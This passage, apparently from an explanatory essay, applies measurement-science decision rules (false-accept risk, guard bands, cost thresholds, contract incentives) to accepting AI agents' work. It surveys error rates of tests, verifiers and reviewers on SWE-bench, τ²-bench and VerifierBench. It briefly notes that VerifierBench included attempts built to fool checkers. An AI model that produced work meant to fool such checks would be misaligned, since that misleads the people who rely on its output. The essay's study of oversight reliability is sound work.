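NASA separates the figures more carefully in a 2010 handbook, now listed as inactive. It calls the probability that an item is both bad and accepted the unconditional false-accept risk, and the probability that an accepted item is bad the conditional false-accept risk. The conditional risk equals the unconditional risk divided by the share of items accepted, so it is larger unless the check accepts everything. According to NASA, journal articles and conference papers use "consumer's risk" to mean the unconditional risk, although that doesn't reflect the consumer's point of view. The handbook attributes this to habit, because nobody developed the conditional version until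 the late 1970s.

For someone who relies on an agent's accepted work, the conditional risk (the chance that accepted work is wrong) is more useful than the unconditional risk (the chance that a piece of work is both wrong and accepted). If an agent's work is always wrong and a check accepts 2 per cent of it, the unconditional risk is only 2 per cent, but all the work that person receives is wrong.

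NASA adds that its formula for conditional risk assumes nobody repairs rejected items and puts them back into service. With agents, an obvious response to rejected work is to send it back for another attempt. Suppose the agent with a base rate of 0.5 retries every task the check rejected, and only 20 per cent of its second attempts are correct because the remaining tasks are harder. About 30 per cent of the work accepted in the second round is wrong. Across both rounds, 13.5 per cent of the accepted work is wrong, compared with 9.5 per cent after the first.

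### Where the base rate comes from, and when it goes stale

Puydarrieux and colleagues explain that factories that make items in series can take their prior knowledge from the charts they use to track production. Laboratories that inspect incoming goods use the supplier's figure, and calibration laboratories use an instrument's past results. JCGM 106 describes measuring a sample from a stable process, one whose average and spread vary only within acceptable limits from sample to sample.

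The closest equivalent for an agent is to take a random sample of its past tasks, get a reference judgement on each, and count how many meet the requirement.

The pass rate on the ordinary check is easier to get but is a different number. With the invented check, an agent with a base rate of 0.2 has a pass rate of 27 per cent, because some of its wrong work passes too. If *s* and *f* are known, the base rate follows from

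p = (pass rate − f) / (s − f)

A vendor's benchmark score has the same weakness, since it is also a pass rate. SWE-bench Verified counted the faulty SymPy patch as a success. The score also measures performance on the benchmark's tasks, which may be easier or harder than the customer's.

A few clean results are weak evidence of an agent's overall reliability. *Decision Rule Guidance* (2026), a handbook for calibration laboratories, calculates that it takes ln(1 − 0.90) / ln(0.95), or 45, clean results in a row to show with 90 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of instruments are in tolerance. If the next result is bad, the figure drops to 91.8 per cent, and it takes about 30 more clean results to get back to 95. By the same formula, someone who reviews ten of an agent's tasks and finds no mistakes can conclude, with the same confidence, only that at least about 79 per cent of the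 agent's work is free of mistakes.

*Decision Rule Guidance* also recommends using history only from similar instruments, with the same manufacturer and model, and warns against mixing different environments and uses. An agent's record can go out of date for similar reasons. A new model version is effectively a different machine, even if the product keeps its name. Harder tasks lower the base rate even if the agent has not changed. A different user may write vaguer instructions or work on a codebase with less documentation. If any of these changes reduces the base rate from 0.9 to 0.7, the share of accepted work that is wrong rises from 1.2 to 4.3 per cent under the invented check.

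In that case the pass rate would also fall, from 86.5 to 69.5 per cent, and a team that tracks it would have a warning. But a new model may also make mistakes that are harder for the check to catch, which raises *f*. The pass rate can then stay the same while more wrong work gets through, and the team would need new reference judgements to detect the change.

When reliability falls below the target, *Decision Rule Guidance* tells laboratories to review the calibrations they performed in the meantime. A team that discovers an outdated base rate likewise needs to review the work it recently accepted, because it based those decisions on a figure that no longer applied.

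Even an up-to-date base rate can be too broad. Suppose an agent gets 90 per cent of routine tasks right and 50 per cent of difficult ones, and handles equal numbers of each. Its overall base rate is 0.7, and 4.3 per cent of its accepted work is wrong. That error rate is too high for every routine task and too low for every difficult one, so a team that can tell beforehand which tasks are difficult should keep separate records for each kind.

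### Control every value, or control the average

Calibration laboratories disagree about which risk to control. In the United States, the disagreement centres on ANSI/NCSL Z540.3, the national standard for calibrating measuring and test equipment, adopted in 2006. According to Keysight's *Z540.3 Calibration Service Explained*, the standard limits the probability of false acceptance in calibration tests to 2 per cent, and its handbook describes six ways to comply. *From Confusion to Clarity* (Zumbrun, Jester and Cenker, 2025) recommends Method 5, which limits the risk at every measured value with guard bands like those for the search page, and Method 6, which limits the average risk.

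Michael Dobbert developed Method 6 and explains it in Keysight's *A Guard-Band Strategy for Managing False-Accept Risk*. He wanted a rule for laboratories that lack a good estimate of the base rate. He noticed that, for a given instrument, the unconditional risk of false acceptance has a maximum, which occurs when the share of devices in tolerance is neither very high nor very low. If nearly all devices are in tolerance, there are few bad ones to accept by mistake, and if very few are, most of the bad ones lie so far outside the limits that even a poor measurement is enough to reject them.

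Suppose the tolerance limits are at −1 and +1 and the expanded uncertainty *U* is 0.5. Without a guard band, the risk peaks at 4.2 per cent, when about 62 per cent of devices are in tolerance. Dobbert's managed guard band is just wide enough to reduce that peak to 2 per cent. Its width is a fraction *M* of *U*, and he fitted a formula to the results of his numerical calculations:

M = 1.04 − exp(0.38 ln(T/U) − 0.54)

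Here *T* is the distance from the centre of the range to either limit. In the example *M* is 0.28, so the laboratory accepts readings between −0.86 and +0.86. A guard band as wide as *U* would narrow that range to between −0.5 and +0.5 and reject many more good devices.

The two methods can lead to opposite decisions about the same device. If the laboratory knows nothing about the device except that it reads 0.86, the chance that its true value is above 1 is about 29 per cent. If that chance must not exceed 2 per cent at any measured value, a device has to read 0.49 or less to pass. Every device that reads between 0.49 and 0.86 therefore passes under Method 6 and fails under this version of Method 5. Zumbrun and colleagues consider both methods defensible, provided the customer chooses one in advance.

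There is a good argument for using average risk when the harm from false acceptances adds up, because a few risky items then matter no more than many slightly risky ones. The managed guard band also rejects fewer good devices. The objection is that whoever receives the device that reads 0.86 does not benefit from the low risk of all the others.

NASA's handbook favours a third approach, which calculates the risk for each item but includes the base rate, as in the 16 per cent for the borderline resistor. It says the base rate often affects the risk more than any other variable. NASA therefore recommends calculating the risk from the reading alone only when nothing is known about the base rate, and does not regard that method as true risk control. The third approach seems the best of the three where a reliable record exists, because it uses all the available evidence and still gives a figure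 for each item.

An average can also look good for reasons unrelated to the check. When NASA's Kennedy Space Center adopted Z540.3 in 2008, the largest cost was analysing the uncertainty of its older calibration procedures. In *Using Reliability to Meet Z540.3's 2 percent Rule*, Mimbs (2011) explains the case for replacing that analysis with a strong record of instruments found in tolerance as evidence of compliance. The reasoning is sound for an unconditional limit, because a laboratory can't wrongly accept more bad instruments than it receives. By the same reasoning, an agent whose work is 98 per cent correct would meet a 2 per cent rule even if nobody checked its work.

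### Which rule suits which of an agent's decisions

Dobbert's rule does not apply to yes-or-no checks. It assumes a property with two symmetrical limits and normally distributed true values centred between them, so it would not fit the search page's single limit either. More importantly, it assumes that very bad items are easy to catch. If a check accepts a fixed 10 per cent of wrong work, the consumer's risk keeps rising as the agent gets worse, without peaking partway, and reaches 10 per cent for an agent that is never right. To keep the consumer's risk to at most 2 per cent at every base rate, the check must accept no more than 2 per cent of wrong work.

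Controlling the average still makes sense for agents when a team has many similar tasks, a current base rate and mistakes that are easy to undo. Sorting support tickets is one example, and routine updates to the libraries a program uses may be another. The limit should apply to the share of accepted work that is wrong. With the invented check, keeping that share to 2 per cent requires a base rate of at least 84 per cent. If the base rate fell below that, the team could no longer rely on the check alone.

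Some decisions need a limit on the risk of each individual item. Zumbrun and colleagues recommend this for aerospace and medical devices, where one false acceptance can do serious harm. Mimbs, in *Conformance Testing*, calls for detailed analysis when a measurement is critical to a life or a mission, and allows simpler rules for most others. For an agent, comparable cases include deleting customer records, changing the code that handles payments and moving a live database to a new system. A low average risk over a thousand ticket-sorting tasks doesn't help estimate the risk of accepting the agent's work on one of these.

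A yes-or-no check makes it harder to control the specific risk of each item, because every accepted item has the same result. Without more information about an item, its specific risk is the share of accepted work on that kind of task that is wrong. The team has no borderline results to reject, so it has to add another check, use a stricter one or find out more about the task.

It also can't rely on the result alone, as a laboratory can with a measured value. A pass from the invented check multiplies the odds that the work is correct by 9.5, but without a base rate there are no odds to multiply. A team about to let a new agent move its first live database has no record from which to estimate a base rate, so it must assume one. If it assumes 0.5, a pass leaves a 9.5 per cent risk that the work is wrong. To reduce that risk to 1 per cent, the team would need a check that still accepts 95 per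 cent of correct work but accepts fewer than one in a hundred wrong attempts.

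## Who bears the cost of a wrong decision

A limit on risk does not settle who bears the consequences of a wrong decision. Suppose the agent's supplier has delivered the faster search page to the company that ordered it, and the benchmark reading is 196 ms. With a limit of 200 ms and a standard uncertainty of 5 ms, there is about a 21 per cent chance that the page is too slow. The supplier wants to be paid and the company wants a page that meets the requirement, so each would prefer the other to bear that risk.

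### How industry allocates the doubt

Under ISO 14253-1, measurement uncertainty counts against the party trying to prove that a result meets or fails a specification. The reading of 196 ms falls in the uncertainty zone, which runs from 191.8 to 208.2 ms at the default confidence of 95 per cent. Neither party can prove its case with that reading, so the verdict depends on which one has the burden of proof.

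This arrangement gives the party with the burden of proof a reason to measure well. If the supplier reduces its standard uncertainty to 2 ms, its pass mark rises to 196.7 ms, so the reading of 196 ms passes. A better benchmark helps the company in the same way, because it could then prove that a page is too slow at 203.3 ms or more.

The rule still leaves room for disputes. ASME's *Guidelines for Decision Rules* (2002), from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, warns that a supplier and a customer may reach opposite verdicts on the same item because they use different instruments or even different decision rules. It advises them to agree before measuring on how to resolve such conflicts, but does not provide a method. They can also disagree about the size of the uncertainty, as ISO (2011) notes in a companion standard. With agents, this may well be harder to settle, since a supplier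 could believe that its tests let through 2 per cent of wrong work while the buyer believes the figure is 20 per cent. ISO 14253-1 also sets aside prior knowledge of what a process produces, so a supplier with an excellent record must meet the same pass mark as a new one.

Simple acceptance, also called shared risk, divides the errors between the buyer and the supplier but does not divide the cost equally. At a reading of exactly 200 ms, a false acceptance and a false rejection are equally likely. If a false acceptance costs the buyer 900 and a false rejection costs the supplier 100, the buyer's expected loss is nine times the supplier's.

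Under ILAC's guidelines, the customer chooses the rule and so takes the risk of both false acceptance and false rejection. ILAC observes that a "fail" can also be expensive for customers, who may at first worry only about false acceptance. When a laboratory fails a measuring instrument, the instrument's owner has to investigate the products made with it and may have to recall them. A company that wrongly rejects an agent's reconciliation of last year's accounts could similarly reopen accounts that were correct.

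That reasoning holds only if the customer both chooses the rule and suffers the loss, which is not true of people who install an open-source library. Sometimes a regulator chooses the rule for everyone. In one of ILAC's examples, the World Anti-Doping Agency adds a guard band of 1.645 times the largest standard uncertainty it permits any laboratory. This gives the athlete the benefit of the doubt and keeps the decision limit the same for every laboratory.

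### The threshold that the costs imply

Phillips and Krystek (2014), in *Assessment of Conformity, Decision Rules and Risk Analysis*, describe acceptance limits chosen to balance the two errors according to the economics of the product. A simple version of that calculation needs only two losses. Let *A* be the loss from accepting a wrong item and *R* the loss from rejecting a correct one, each compared with making the right decision. Let *q* be the conformance probability, given everything known about the item, including the base rate. Then

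expected loss from accepting = (1 − q)A

expected loss from rejecting = qR

Accepting is cheaper when (1 − q)A is less than qR, which rearranges to

q > A / (A + R)

Suppose that a wrong change to a company's billing code costs 900 to trace and repair, and that rejecting a correct one costs 100 because someone has to rewrite it (both figures are invented). The threshold for accepting a change is then a 900/1,000, or 90 per cent, chance that it is correct. If the chance is 85 per cent, accepting the change has an expected loss of 135 and rejecting it an expected loss of 85, so the company should reject it even though it is probably correct.

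*R* covers only the cost of discarding good work. If the change is wrong, somebody has to rewrite it whether the company accepts or rejects it, so the decision doesn't cause that expense.

The formula can also show what ratio of losses would justify a given rule. With little prior knowledge about an item, simple acceptance makes sense if the two losses are equal, because it accepts anything with at least an even chance of conforming. ISO's default of 95 per cent makes sense if a false acceptance is 19 times as bad as a false rejection, and the older guard band of 2*u* makes sense if it is about 43 times as bad. The police who wanted to be 99.9 per cent sure before issuing a speeding ticket were treating one wrongful ticket as equivalent to 999 missed offences. A company that adopts ISO's default for its agents is assuming a ratio of 19 to 1, and it should check whether that matches its own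 losses. The billing change, with a ratio of 9 to 1, would require less certainty than ISO's default.

For a yes-or-no check, odds are again easier to use. The company should accept an item when the odds that it is correct exceed A/R, here 9 to 1. The invented check in the previous section accepts 95 per cent of correct work and 10 per cent of wrong work, so a pass multiplies the odds by 9.5. Accepting work that passed therefore makes sense if the agent's base rate is above about 0.49. A failure divides the odds by 18, so accepting work that failed would make sense only if the base rate were above 0.994. If the base rate is below 0.49 or above 0.994, the check is a waste of money because its result cannot change the decision.

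### When a second check is worth paying for

The company has a third option, which is to find out more before deciding. Suppose a senior engineer can establish for certain whether the billing change is correct, at a cost of 30. The company then pays 30 and avoids both errors. This is cheaper than rejecting straight away if 100*q* is more than 30, and cheaper than accepting straight away if 900(1 − *q*) is more than 30. Both conditions hold when

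0.30 < q < 0.967

In general, a perfect second check that costs *c* is worthwhile when *q* is between c/R and 1 − c/A. The check saves the most at the original threshold of 0.90, where accepting and rejecting each have an expected loss of 90 and hiring the engineer saves 60 after the fee. If the engineer charged more than 90, the check would not be worthwhile at any value of *q*.

With the same costs, the company would accept the search page at readings up to 190.8 ms, reject it above 202.6 ms, and get a better measurement for anything in between. This middle zone extends 9.2 ms below the limit but only 2.6 ms above it, because accepting a slow page costs much more than rejecting a fast one. ILAC's "conditional pass" and "conditional fail" zones, by contrast, have the same width on either side of the limit.

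Whether the engineer should review the work that passes the invented check or the work that fails it depends on how good the agent is. With a base rate of 0.5, work that passes has about a 90 per cent chance of being correct. Accepting it without review has an expected loss of 86, so the engineer should review it. Work that fails has only a 5 per cent chance of being correct and can be rejected without review. With a base rate of 0.95, work that passes is 99.4 per cent likely to be correct and needs no review, but about half of the work that fails is also correct, and rejecting it all would lose 51 per item. If its agent improves a good deal, a team that has been reviewing accepted work should probably switch to reviewing the work that fails.

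Reviewers make mistakes, and a review is much less useful if the reviewer misses the same faults as the tests. Suppose a reviewer checks work that passed the tests, from the earlier agent with a base rate of 0.5, and accepts 95 per cent of the correct items and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. The expected loss is about 52 per item, including the fee of 30, compared with 86 without review. But the wrong items are the ones the tests missed. If the reviewer overlooks the same kinds of fault and accepts 80 per cent of them, the expected loss rises to 103, and the company would do better to skip the review.

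### A verifier that cost less than a cent

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, measured both kinds of error for a check that takes very few resources to run. A harness is the software around a model that gives it plans, connects it to tools and determines when a task is finished. The researchers ran six models on 16 tasks from the Retail part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles a customer's request by looking up and changing records, for example to exchange an item or cancel an order. They compared seven harnesses, with up to three attempts for each model and task, and collected 1,547 runs. They judged the check against the benchmark's hidden scoring of each run.

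One harness added nothing except a verifier. After the agent had finished, the same model read at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and could reject the result. It had no access to the database. The counts for the 229 runs with this harness were:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | 76 | 48 | 124 |
| **Rejected by the verifier** | 16 | 83 | 99 |
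| **Ended without a claim of completion** | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The verifier rejected 83 of the 137 wrong runs and 16 of the 92 correct ones. It reduced the share of all runs that the company wrongly accepted from 57.2 to 21.0 per cent, a large improvement for less than a cent per run. Of the 124 runs accepted after the check, 48 were wrong, or 39 per cent, compared with 59 per cent of the completed runs before it. The 39 per cent is the chance that accepted work is wrong, and it is higher than 21.0 per cent because it leaves rejected runs out of the denominator.

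An accepted run therefore had a 61 per cent chance of being correct, which justifies acceptance only if a false acceptance costs less than about 1.6 times as much as a false rejection. At the 9 to 1 ratio used for the billing change, this verifier's approval does not justify acceptance. The chance was this low mainly because the models completed only 40 per cent of these runs correctly. The same check could be enough to justify accepting a stronger agent's work. In a smaller trial on airline tasks, the verifier again caught 61 per cent of wrong runs but rejected 7 of the 17 correct ones. Seventeen runs are too few for a precise rate, but the result suggests that a check's false rejection rate can vary considerably between kinds of work.

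Zhang and colleagues also put a value on each harness, compared with a minimal one:

value = V × (increase in success rate) + L × (reduction in false acceptances) − added cost

*V* is the value of a successful run, and *L*, the liability, is the loss from a false acceptance, corresponding to *A*. The researchers averaged over *V* of $1, $5 and $20. On tasks that change the database, giving the agent a prewritten plan was worth $1.97 per run when *L* was $2, and adding the verifier was worth $1.53. When *L* was $200, the plan was worth $35 and the verifier $97. Once the liability exceeds a few dollars, catching the agent's failures is worth more than helping it succeed.

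However, the formula includes no loss for correct work that the verifier rejects, because it counts a run as a success whenever the hidden scoring marks it correct. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a company would have to account for this cost separately. As a result of the omission, a program that rejected every run would score better than the verifier. It would prevent 131 false acceptances instead of 83, which at a liability of $200 is worth $114 per run instead of $72.

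Adding the missing loss *R* corrects this. Compared with accepting every completed run, the verifier saves 83*A* and costs 16*R*. Compared with rejecting every run, it saves 76*R* and costs 48*A*. It therefore beats both alternatives only when *A* is between about 0.2 and 1.6 times *R*. If withholding a correct run loses its whole value, so that *R* equals *V*, only one of the study's six combinations of *V* and *L* is in that range (a value of $5 and a liability of $2). Rejecting every run is best for four of the others, and accepting every run is best for the remaining one.

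The formula also overstates the verifier's benefit. It assumes that each rejection avoids all of *L*, but the verifier runs after the agent has changed the database, and rejecting a wrong refund does not reverse it.

### The cost of doing without the agent

A company that rejects all of an agent's work still has to get the work done, usually by people. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, shows what happens when a measure of performance leaves this cost out. Suppose an agent gets worse and begins to fail on a share p₁ of its tasks. The company can withdraw it and use a fallback, such as human staff, which fails on a smaller share p₂ and costs an extra *k* per task, where one failure counts as a loss of 1. Over *T* tasks,

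failures avoided by withdrawing = (p₁ − p₂)T

extra cost of the fallback = kT

Withdrawing the agent costs less than keeping it only if *k* is less than p₁ − p₂. But a regulator or manager who counts only failures will always see an improvement after withdrawal, however much the fallback costs.

deVadoss illustrates this with 2,000 simulated sequences of 2,000 tasks each. Halfway through, the agent's failure rate rises from 2 per cent to either 8 or 20 per cent, while the fallback fails 1 per cent of the time. A monitoring program watches for failures and switches to the fallback when it raises an alarm. After the larger rise, it does so in every sequence, after 55 tasks on average, and cuts the mean number of failures from 219.9 to 40.6. Whether that is worthwhile depends on *k*. At 0.15, switching reduces the total loss by 37.7, and at 0.20 it increases it by 9.5. The break-even point is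 0.19, as the formula predicts. After the smaller rise, the monitor raises an alarm in only 45 per cent of sequences, failures fall from 100.2 to 84.1, and the break-even point is 0.07.

The simulation involves no real agents and its result is simple arithmetic, but it shows how easily a falling incident count can mislead. If a failure costs 900 and each task done by a person costs an extra 150, withdrawing an agent that fails 20 per cent of the time saves 171 per task in avoided failures, which is more than the extra 150. Withdrawing one that fails 8 per cent of the time saves only 63, though the incident count would fall in both cases.

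deVadoss therefore wants incident records to include how many tasks went to the fallback and what that cost. The remedy depends on companies disclosing the cost or regulators estimating it. It also treats every failure as equally harmful, so a rare disaster would need a much larger weight than one.

### Contracts that pay by result

Under outcome-based pricing, a customer pays for each task an agent completes instead of for the time or computing power it uses. The customer owes payment once it accepts the work, so both sides have a financial interest in how the work is checked.

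Each side's preferred threshold is *A*/(*A* + *R*), where *A* is its own loss when bad work is accepted and *R* is its own loss when good work is rejected. A supplier that loses its fee when the buyer rejects good work, but loses nothing when the buyer accepts bad work, has a threshold of zero and prefers a check that accepts everything. A buyer that loses 900 from accepting bad work and nothing from rejecting good work has a threshold of 1 and prefers a check that accepts only work that is certain to be good. If the supplier loses 100 when good work is rejected, a threshold of 0.90 minimises their combined loss, but neither side has a reason to choose it.

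A buyer usually loses something from a false rejection, because it has to get the work done some other way. But it can avoid that loss more easily when the work comes from an AI agent. A factory takes back a rejected gauge block, whereas a buyer who rejects an agent's patch has already seen it and can keep a copy. Unless the contract forbids or charges for the use of rejected work, a dishonest buyer could reject everything and use the best of it.

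A promise to refund the fee for bad work does not on its own make the supplier careful. Suppose a contract pays a fee of 50 per accepted task. If the supplier submits doubtful work and the buyer later discovers that it is wrong, the supplier returns the 50 and is no worse off than if it had withheld the work. If the buyer never notices, the supplier keeps the money. Unless its reputation suffers, the supplier gains by submitting everything.

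To make the supplier withhold work that has less than a 90 per cent chance of being correct, the contract needs a penalty on top of the refund. If the buyer finds every mistake, the penalty has to be 450, because at that threshold the expected fee (0.9 × 50) equals the expected penalty (0.1 × 450). If the buyer finds only half the mistakes, the penalty has to be 950, because the supplier pays it half as often and keeps the fee for the mistakes the buyer misses.

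The number of mistakes a buyer finds in time depends partly on the acceptance period, which is the time it has to inspect the work and object. If the buyer doesn't object by the end of this period, the contract may treat the work as accepted. That is reasonable when a supplier delivers one large piece of work, but an agent can deliver far more than the buyer can review in time. If an agent delivers 500 patches and each takes 20 minutes to review, one reviewer needs about 167 hours, but an acceptance period of two working weeks allows only 80. More than half the patches would then be accepted without review. To prevent this, the acceptance period would have to grow with the amount of work delivered, or the contract would have to limit how much the agent can deliver at once.

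The end of the period can also shift the burden of proof. Suppose a contract adopts ISO's rule and requires the supplier to prove conformity on delivery, but the buyer to prove nonconformity when it asks for a refund. A search page measured at 200 ms on delivery fails, because the supplier must show 191.8 ms or less. If the buyer gets the same reading but measures only after the period has ended, it can't obtain a refund, because it must show 208.2 ms or more.

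The contract also has to specify who decides whether a task is resolved. If the supplier's software decides, the supplier controls the check that determines its income, and even a rule that sounds objective can favour it. For instance, a support agent's conversation might count as resolved when the customer has not replied for two days, but the customer may have given up. If the buyer decides, it can avoid paying by being strict. The two sides could instead send disputed items to a reviewer neither controls, following ASME's advice to settle the procedure beforehand. They would also need to agree who pays the reviewer. If the loser pays, the supplier has less reason to defend bad work and the buyer has less reason to reject good work, provided the reviewer is usually right.

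## How often tests, judges and reviewers are wrong

The check in the earlier examples accepts 95 per cent of correct work and 10 per cent of wrong work, but these figures are hypothetical. Most checks that researchers have measured do worse, and many make mostly one kind of error. Some accept nearly half of all wrong work, while others reject most correct work.

### Tests that pass wrong patches

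SWE-bench Verified takes its tests from open-source projects, whose developers wrote them to confirm particular fixes. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows how such tests can accept bad patches as well as good ones. In one task, Django, a web framework, has to give a database password to a program that accepts only text, so Django's developers convert the password to text first. Their test tries only a password that is already text, so 25 agents' patches passed it without the conversion.

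To look for more gaps like this, Yu and colleagues had a language model write tests for relevant lines of code that the original tests never ran. They then had it write faulty patches that still passed, and added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 19.8 per cent of the top 30 agents' previously passing patches (2,184 of 11,041). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent.

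The 19.8 per cent is the share of accepted patches that were wrong. The tests' false-acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong patches they accepted, is much higher for the leading agent. If the stronger tests are right, 37.8 per cent of that agent's attempts were wrong. The original tests accepted some of these, amounting to 16.6 per cent of all its attempts, so their false-acceptance rate was 16.6/37.8, or 44 per cent.

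The stronger tests can be wrong too. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that extra tests can expose missed faults but also reject valid alternatives to the developers' fix. Yu and colleagues tried to find and loosen tests that reject valid patches, but some of the 2,184 patches may still be correct. The leading agents in their study date from 2025. Better agents submit fewer wrong patches, so a smaller share of accepted work is wrong, but the gaps in the original tests remain.

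Programming contests use tests designed to catch wrong answers, and such tests can be much more reliable. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports on 216 patches that passed these tests but differed from the reference solution. Only 4 of them, or 1.85 per cent, were wrong. Contest problems are also small and fully specified, so a team that maintains a large codebase shouldn't expect a rate this low.

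### Tests that fail correct patches

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of these tasks. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required implementation details that a correct patch didn't need. In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the task description did not mention, and the other 5.1 per cent had miscellaneous problems.

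In a task from pylint, a tool that inspects Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In a SymPy task, the tests cover three bugs that the developers had fixed at once, but the description covers only one of them.

METR's study found a much lower rate of flawed tests than OpenAI's audit did. Maintainers in the METR study reviewed 31 patches that had failed the automated tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue. The rates differ mainly because OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model kept failing. Flawed tests are one cause of repeated failure, so they are much more common in that group than in the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, which is 59 per cent of the tasks examined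 but only 16 per cent of all 500. Any flawed tasks among the 362 not examined would raise the 16 per cent figure.

The two studies also counted different things. OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject correct work, while METR counted patches that the tests had rejected but a maintainer would merge. METR's count therefore leaves out wrong patches that failed flawed tests, as well as any working patches that failed the tests but that a maintainer might also turn down for untidy code. METR's sample was also small and not random. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19 per cent.

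How often a flawed test rejects correct work can also depend on what the agent has seen in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. An agent working only from the description would probably have failed. The same kind of test would reject more correct work on a company's private code, which the agent has not seen in training.

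OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, and later audited that as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 as broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark). Software engineers, five to a task, classed 249 as broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation, in a post that The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to 8 July 2026.

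The 30 per cent of tasks counted as broken includes tasks with tests that are too strict and tasks with tests that are too weak, so it is not a rate of false rejections or of false acceptances. Weak tests were the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1 per cent according to the agent review. The best model had by then passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks. If 30 per cent are broken, the broken tasks it passed must make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of those passes were probably false acceptances, and others may reflect lucky guesses or memory.

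The reviewers looked only at the flagged tasks, so they would have missed flaws in the other 445. A separate audit of the whole set, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15 to 24 per cent of tasks were unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow. That range doesn't count weak tests, so it is compatible with OpenAI's estimate.

### Human reviewers as a reference

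Researchers often judge automated checks against human reviewers, whose own error rates are harder to find. METR measured one by asking maintainers to review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers would have merged only 68 per cent of them.

The third of the human patches that the maintainers rejected were not necessarily bad. The maintainers rated the human patches on average as 90 per cent of the way to being mergeable, so many of the disagreements were probably about finishing touches. The maintainers also did not have the automated tests and style checks they normally use, although METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. Some of the issues were years old, and the projects' standards may have changed since.

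METR therefore reports its main result in two ways. The raw figures count every rejection as correct. The adjusted figures divide the maintainers' merge rate by 0.68, so that human patches would score 100 per cent. METR gives the two gaps in the table below, and the other figures are calculated from them.

| Average over five models | Raw | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that passed the tests | 58% | 58% |
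| Attempts the maintainers would merge | 23% | 33% |
| Gap | 34.9 points | 24.2 points |
| Share of test-passing patches that should not be merged | 61% | 42% |

The raw figures imply that most of the work the tests accept is unfit to merge, but the adjusted figures suggest that most of it is fit.

The adjustment assumes that all 47 human patches deserved to be merged, that maintainers wrongly reject agents' patches as often as human ones, and that they never merge a bad patch. If they would merge 10 per cent of the bad patches that pass the tests, the 42 per cent in the table becomes 49 per cent. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, in which case the 68 per cent baseline is too high and the real gap is smaller. Because the baseline comes from only 47 patches, it could plausibly be from 54 to 80 per cent, which alone would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and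 29 points. METR's published margins of error do not include this uncertainty.

A perfect check can look bad when it is measured against an unreliable reference. Suppose half of an agent's 100 patches are correct, and a check accepts exactly those 50. A reviewer who rejects 32 per cent of correct patches and every wrong one will reject 16 of the 50, so 32 per cent of the work the check accepted will look wrong. The reviewer will reject 66 patches in total. Because the check accepted 16 of those 66, its false-acceptance rate will appear to be 24 per cent when it is really zero.

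METR's adjusted gap also varied by project. It was 18.3 points for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, 23.3 for the documentation tool Sphinx and 43.1 for the testing tool pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer reviewing patches, so pytest's larger gap could mean that agents write worse patches for it or that its maintainer is stricter.

Reviewers may also treat AI-written work differently. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without asking for more explanation, a change that had passed its automated tests. For changes that reorganise existing code, 146 respondents were less willing if an AI had written the change, and 21 were more willing. The difference was smallest for added tests, where 81 were less willing and 39 more willing. Some of this caution may be sensible, because a reviewer who expects AI-written patches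 to be wrong more often should want more evidence. But if it leads reviewers to reject correct work, a second reviewer with the same attitude won't fix the problem. METR says its maintainers might have guessed from the style which patches an AI had written.

METR's patches came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but had more patches rejected for poor code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. Newer models may therefore do considerably better than these figures suggest, particularly if a team lets them respond to review comments.

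### Checkers written by agents

A company with no suitable tests can ask an agent to write some. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the instructions and environment for 222 tasks that involved calling software tools, changing records and fixing code. Each model was asked to write checkers, programs that would pass correct attempts and fail wrong ones. The researchers then ran the checkers on 4,993 attempts they had prepared, including correct solutions reached in unusual ways and deliberate attempts to fool the checker.

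The checkers were much better at rejecting wrong work than at accepting correct work. Depending on the model, they rejected 79.2 to 96.3 per cent of wrong attempts but accepted only 21.1 to 70.2 per cent of correct ones. The best model overall, GPT-6 Astra, rejected 94.6 per cent of wrong attempts and accepted 67.4 per cent of correct ones. Averaged over the models, the checkers accepted 79.2 per cent of correct attempts on tool-calling tasks, but only 40.2 per cent on code and 27.7 per cent on tasks that change records.

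Most of the false rejections came from checkers that rejected every attempt at their task. Such checkers accounted for 88 to 96 per cent of false rejections in the nine models whose results Yin and colleagues analysed task by task. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, about a third of the model's checkers rejected every attempt. The rest must therefore have accepted roughly 97 per cent of correct attempts and between 7 and 11 per cent of wrong ones. The average acceptance rate for correct attempts, about 66 per cent, describes hardly any of these checkers, because most accepted either nearly all correct attempts or none.

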